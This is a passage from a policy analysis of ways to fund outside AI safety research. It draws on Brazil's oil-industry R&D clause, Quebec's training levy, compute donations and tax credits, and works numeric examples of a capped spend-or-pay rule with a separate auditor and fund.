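Brazil's oil regulator, the ANP, has put a research clause in its contracts with oil companies since 1998. The company owes 1% of a field's gross revenue, but only if the field is especially productive or profitable, as Mayer Brown's *Research, Development and Innovation in the O&G Industry* (2022) explains. The company has until 30 June of the following year to invest the money. The required split depends on when it won the contract:

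| Bidding round | Accredited research institutions | Brazilian companies | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the 10th | At least 50% | No minimum | Up to 50%, in the company's own Brazilian laboratories or at other Brazilian companies |
| 11th to 13th | At least 50% | At least 10% | Up to 40%, in its own laboratories or elsewhere |
| 14th onwards | 30–40% | 30–40% | 20–40%, in its own laboratories or elsewhere |

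A company whose field has revenue of 10 billion reais must therefore spend 100 million. Under the newest contracts, between 30 and 40 million goes to universities and research institutes, and the company can spend at most 40 million in its own laboratories. Universities can also receive some of the remainder, but their guaranteed minimum has fallen from 50% to 30%.

This differs from a levy because most of the money never enters a common pool. The ANP decides which institutions qualify, inspects the spending and approves certain projects in advance, but the company generally chooses whom to fund and for what. One exception is a scholarship programme run by Finep, a state-owned funding body, which companies can also use to meet their obligation. An AI rule that copied the clause would get money to outside researchers without making them independent of developers, because developers would still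 generally choose whom to fund.

By early 2024 the clause had produced more than 26 billion reais of investment, according to IBP's *The RD&I Clause in the Oil and Natural Gas Industry* (2024). More than 170 institutions could receive the money. It helped pay for laboratories across the country, a particle accelerator called Sirius that scientists in many fields use, and a supercomputer in Salvador. Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, developed a system for separating carbon dioxide from oil and gas on the seabed. The regulator's scholarship programme trained 8,290 people between 1999 and 2015.

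IBP represents the oil industry and was defending the clause against changes, so it had a strong incentive to choose the best examples. Its figures don't show how much of this research companies or the government would have funded anyway. Exploration and production accounted for 56% of the projects authorised since 2016, which suggests that much of the money still went to the industry's own problems.

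IBP's account features laboratories and large equipment prominently but doesn't include their share of the spending. Buying them may have been sensible, because a university can't do experimental research without them. But a building is an easy way to spend a large sum before a deadline, and it needs staff and maintenance long after the grant ends. An AI fund could make the same mistake with chips, which go out of date much faster than laboratories. The law could require any equipment grant to include money for people to use the equipment.

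The regulator also expanded the range of eligible work in 2022, according to ApexBrasil, the country's trade promotion agency. Mayer Brown notes that the changes clarified the position of renewable energy projects. The expansion was reasonable for an oil industry facing a change in energy sources. With AI, though, each expansion of "safety" to cover other useful work, such as making chatbots more accurate, would leave less money for research that developers neglect.

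### A $1 billion obligation

An AI rule could combine Quebec's payment for shortfalls with a Brazilian limit on what the company may spend on itself. Suppose a developer has a research and development budget of $10 billion and owes 10% of it, or $1 billion. It can deduct its own safety research, but the deduction can't exceed 70% of the obligation:

payment = $1 billion − the smaller of (credit rate × in-house spending) and $700 million.

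With a credit rate of 100%, a developer that does $600 million of qualifying work pays $400 million into the fund. If it raises its in-house work to $700 million, it pays $300 million, and further in-house work doesn't reduce the payment.

The table shows how a lower cap or credit rate would affect the decision to do the extra $100 million of work.

| Rule | Payment with $600 million in-house | Payment with $700 million in-house | Net cost of the extra work |
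|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit, 70% cap | $400 million | $300 million | Nothing |
| Half credit, 70% cap | $700 million | $650 million | $50 million |
| Full credit, 50% cap | $500 million | $500 million | $100 million |

Suppose the extra work would add $60 million to the value of the developer's products. The developer wouldn't spend $100 million on it without a rule, or under the 50% cap. It would do the work under either version with the 70% cap, because the work would cost it nothing under one and $50 million under the other. If the work were worth only $30 million, the developer would do it only with full credit.

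With full credit, almost any in-house project is better for the company than paying the fund, so it will probably spend up to the cap. The cap then largely determines the fund's income. Without a cap, this developer could spend $1 billion on its own research and pay the fund nothing, much as most Quebec employers do.

The hybrid also improves the mix of research. In the earlier example, a developer captured 80% of the value of one kind of safety research and 20% of another, and a $1 billion mandate produced $2.43 billion of value. Under the hybrid, the same developer puts $700 million into the research it prefers, and the fund can spend $300 million on the kind with widely shared benefits. The total value rises to $2.77 billion, close to the $2.83 billion from an even split. But if the fund wastes half its money, the total drops to $2.45 billion, barely more than under the mandate.

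A lower credit rate raises more money from the levy but costs the developer more. If the developer does $600 million of in-house work at half credit, it spends $1.3 billion in total, compared with $1 billion at full credit. A legislature that halved the credit would probably want to reduce the 10% obligation too.

Credit rates could also vary by type of work. Since 2016 Quebec has allowed its labour commission to give some training expenses more or less weight than others, for instance to encourage internships. An AI law might give full credit for published research and half credit for research the company keeps secret. Changing which questions a company studies would take a larger gap between rates. If a developer gains 80 cents from each dollar of product-related research and 20 cents from each dollar of shared research, it will prefer shared research only if the credit for it is more than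 60 cents per dollar higher.

The 10% obligation is only an illustration. Five developers of this size would pay the fund at least $1.5 billion a year, far more than outside researchers could use well at first. With a 1% obligation, they would pay at least $150 million.

### Donating computing power

The AI Futures Project would let a company meet its safety compute floor by donating computing power to outside AI safety non-profits. The company would choose the recipient, as under Brazil's clause, but it would not have to give outsiders any particular share.

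Companies might donate more than we would expect, because research they run themselves under the floor has to be public, including most of the code, while donating chips reveals nothing about how they build their models. A company worried about its secrets could do its most sensitive safety work outside the floor and donate the required computing power. Capability research would also be harder to disguise as a donation, provided that the recipient was really independent. Non-profit status alone isn't enough to show independence, since OpenAI began as a non-profit, so the law would need a separate test, perhaps like Brazil's accreditation of research institutions.

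Suppose the floor requires a company to set aside 50,000 chips, and the company uses 45,000 itself and donates 5,000. At a rental price of $3 an hour per chip, the donation is worth about $131 million a year. A small non-profit couldn't use that many chips without more staff. If the company could instead pay the $131 million into a fund, the fund could divide it between staff and computing power, and the floor would become a spend-or-pay rule.

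### Rewarding developers instead of charging them

Tax credits leave the spending decision to the developer and make taxpayers share the cost. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% credit for AI safety and security research. A company would have to publish its findings, with redactions for security, and maintain a public policy on how it manages risks as its models improve. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

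To qualify, a company would also have to spend more than it did the year before. Congress would need to specify whether the credit applies only to the increase or to all of the company's safety spending. If a developer raised its safety spending from $600 million to $700 million, a credit on the increase would be worth $25 million, while a credit on the whole amount would be worth $175 million. The larger credit would mostly reward research the company was already doing.

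A credit on the increase alone would instead reward uneven spending. A developer that spent $700 million two years in a row would get nothing in the second year, but one that alternated between $600 million and $700 million would collect $25 million every other year. Congress could reduce this problem by measuring the increase against average spending over several years.

The eight eligible areas include data privacy, bias and how well people work with AI, and work on any of these can help a company sell its products. A credit may also mean little to a developer that owes no income tax, unless the government pays the credit in cash. Ramzanali found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI owed none.

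Canada's experience with training subsidies isn't encouraging. Quebec had a refundable tax credit for five years before it adopted the 1% rule, and the results were mixed, according to Savard and Blais. Dostie and colleagues found that subsidy programmes in other provinces had many administrative problems and probably did no better than Quebec's rule. Training is different from research, though, and economists have generally found that research tax credits increase research spending.

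*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, by the Alabama law professors Eyal and Arbel, combines rewards with charges. It proposes adapting existing research tax credits to favour safety and giving tax credits to customers who buy safe AI products. It would also charge rising tax penalties for non-compliance and spend the revenue on public safety research. The penalties make this closer to a spend-or-pay rule, but they would raise less for research as companies became more compliant, and nothing if every company complied. The customer credit would also require someone to certify which products were safe, and the science for that is still weak.

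| Arrangement | Can a developer avoid contributing? | Amount guaranteed to outside researchers | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% tax credit | Yes | None | The developer, if it uses any |
| Eyal and Arbel's plan | Not without a penalty | None if everyone complies | Public research programmes |
| Compute floor with donations | No | None | The developer |
| Fixed split, as in Brazil | No | A set share | Mostly the company |
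| Spend-or-pay rule with a 70% cap | No | At least 30% of the obligation | The fund |

### An auditor as well as a fund

The capped rule does the most for outside researchers while still rewarding in-house work, but it needs both an auditor to decide which of a company's projects count as safety and a fund capable of awarding grants. A plain levy doesn't need the auditor, and an in-house mandate doesn't need the fund.

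The auditor's job would be difficult because companies could save so much by relabelling. With full credit, the developer in the example could describe $100 million of ordinary product testing as safety research and cut its payment by $100 million. If auditors caught one such claim in five, making false claims unprofitable would require a penalty of more than $400 million on top of the $100 million owed.

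Because of the cap, a developer with $600 million of genuine safety research can gain at most $100 million by relabelling, and the fund receives at least $300 million however much the developer relabels. A lower credit rate also weakens the incentive to relabel, since each relabelled dollar saves only 50 cents at half credit.

This work can become technical even for staff training, as Quebec found. Employers there told the government that it was complicated to work out which expenses counted, and Canadian HR Reporter's *Pluses, minuses to 1 per cent training obligation in Quebec* described audits of the 1% rule as a highly specialised field. Brazil's regulator asks for a work plan within 90 days of a project's start and financial and technical reports within 120 days of its end, according to Mayer Brown. An AI auditor could ask for similar documents and, with only a handful of companies to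 check, could read the plans for all their large projects. Quebec could never do that for almost 10,000 employers. But the auditor would need people who understood frontier research, and the fund would want to hire some of them too.

The fund would also have trouble planning, because its income would depend on how much research the companies did themselves. The developer in the example might pay between $300 million and $1 billion. The fund could base its long-term grants on the guaranteed minimum and spend anything above it on one-off costs, such as computing power.

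A company might also close its safety team and pay the full $1 billion. It would have little reason to do so if in-house spending earned full credit, but if the credit were low, some companies might find paying simpler. Developers need their own researchers to apply what others discover, so the law could require them to spend a minimum share of the obligation, perhaps 20%, in-house.

The auditor should be separate from the fund. Below the cap, a company would owe the fund another dollar for every dollar of its research that the auditor rejected, so a fund that audited its own payers would profit from being too strict.
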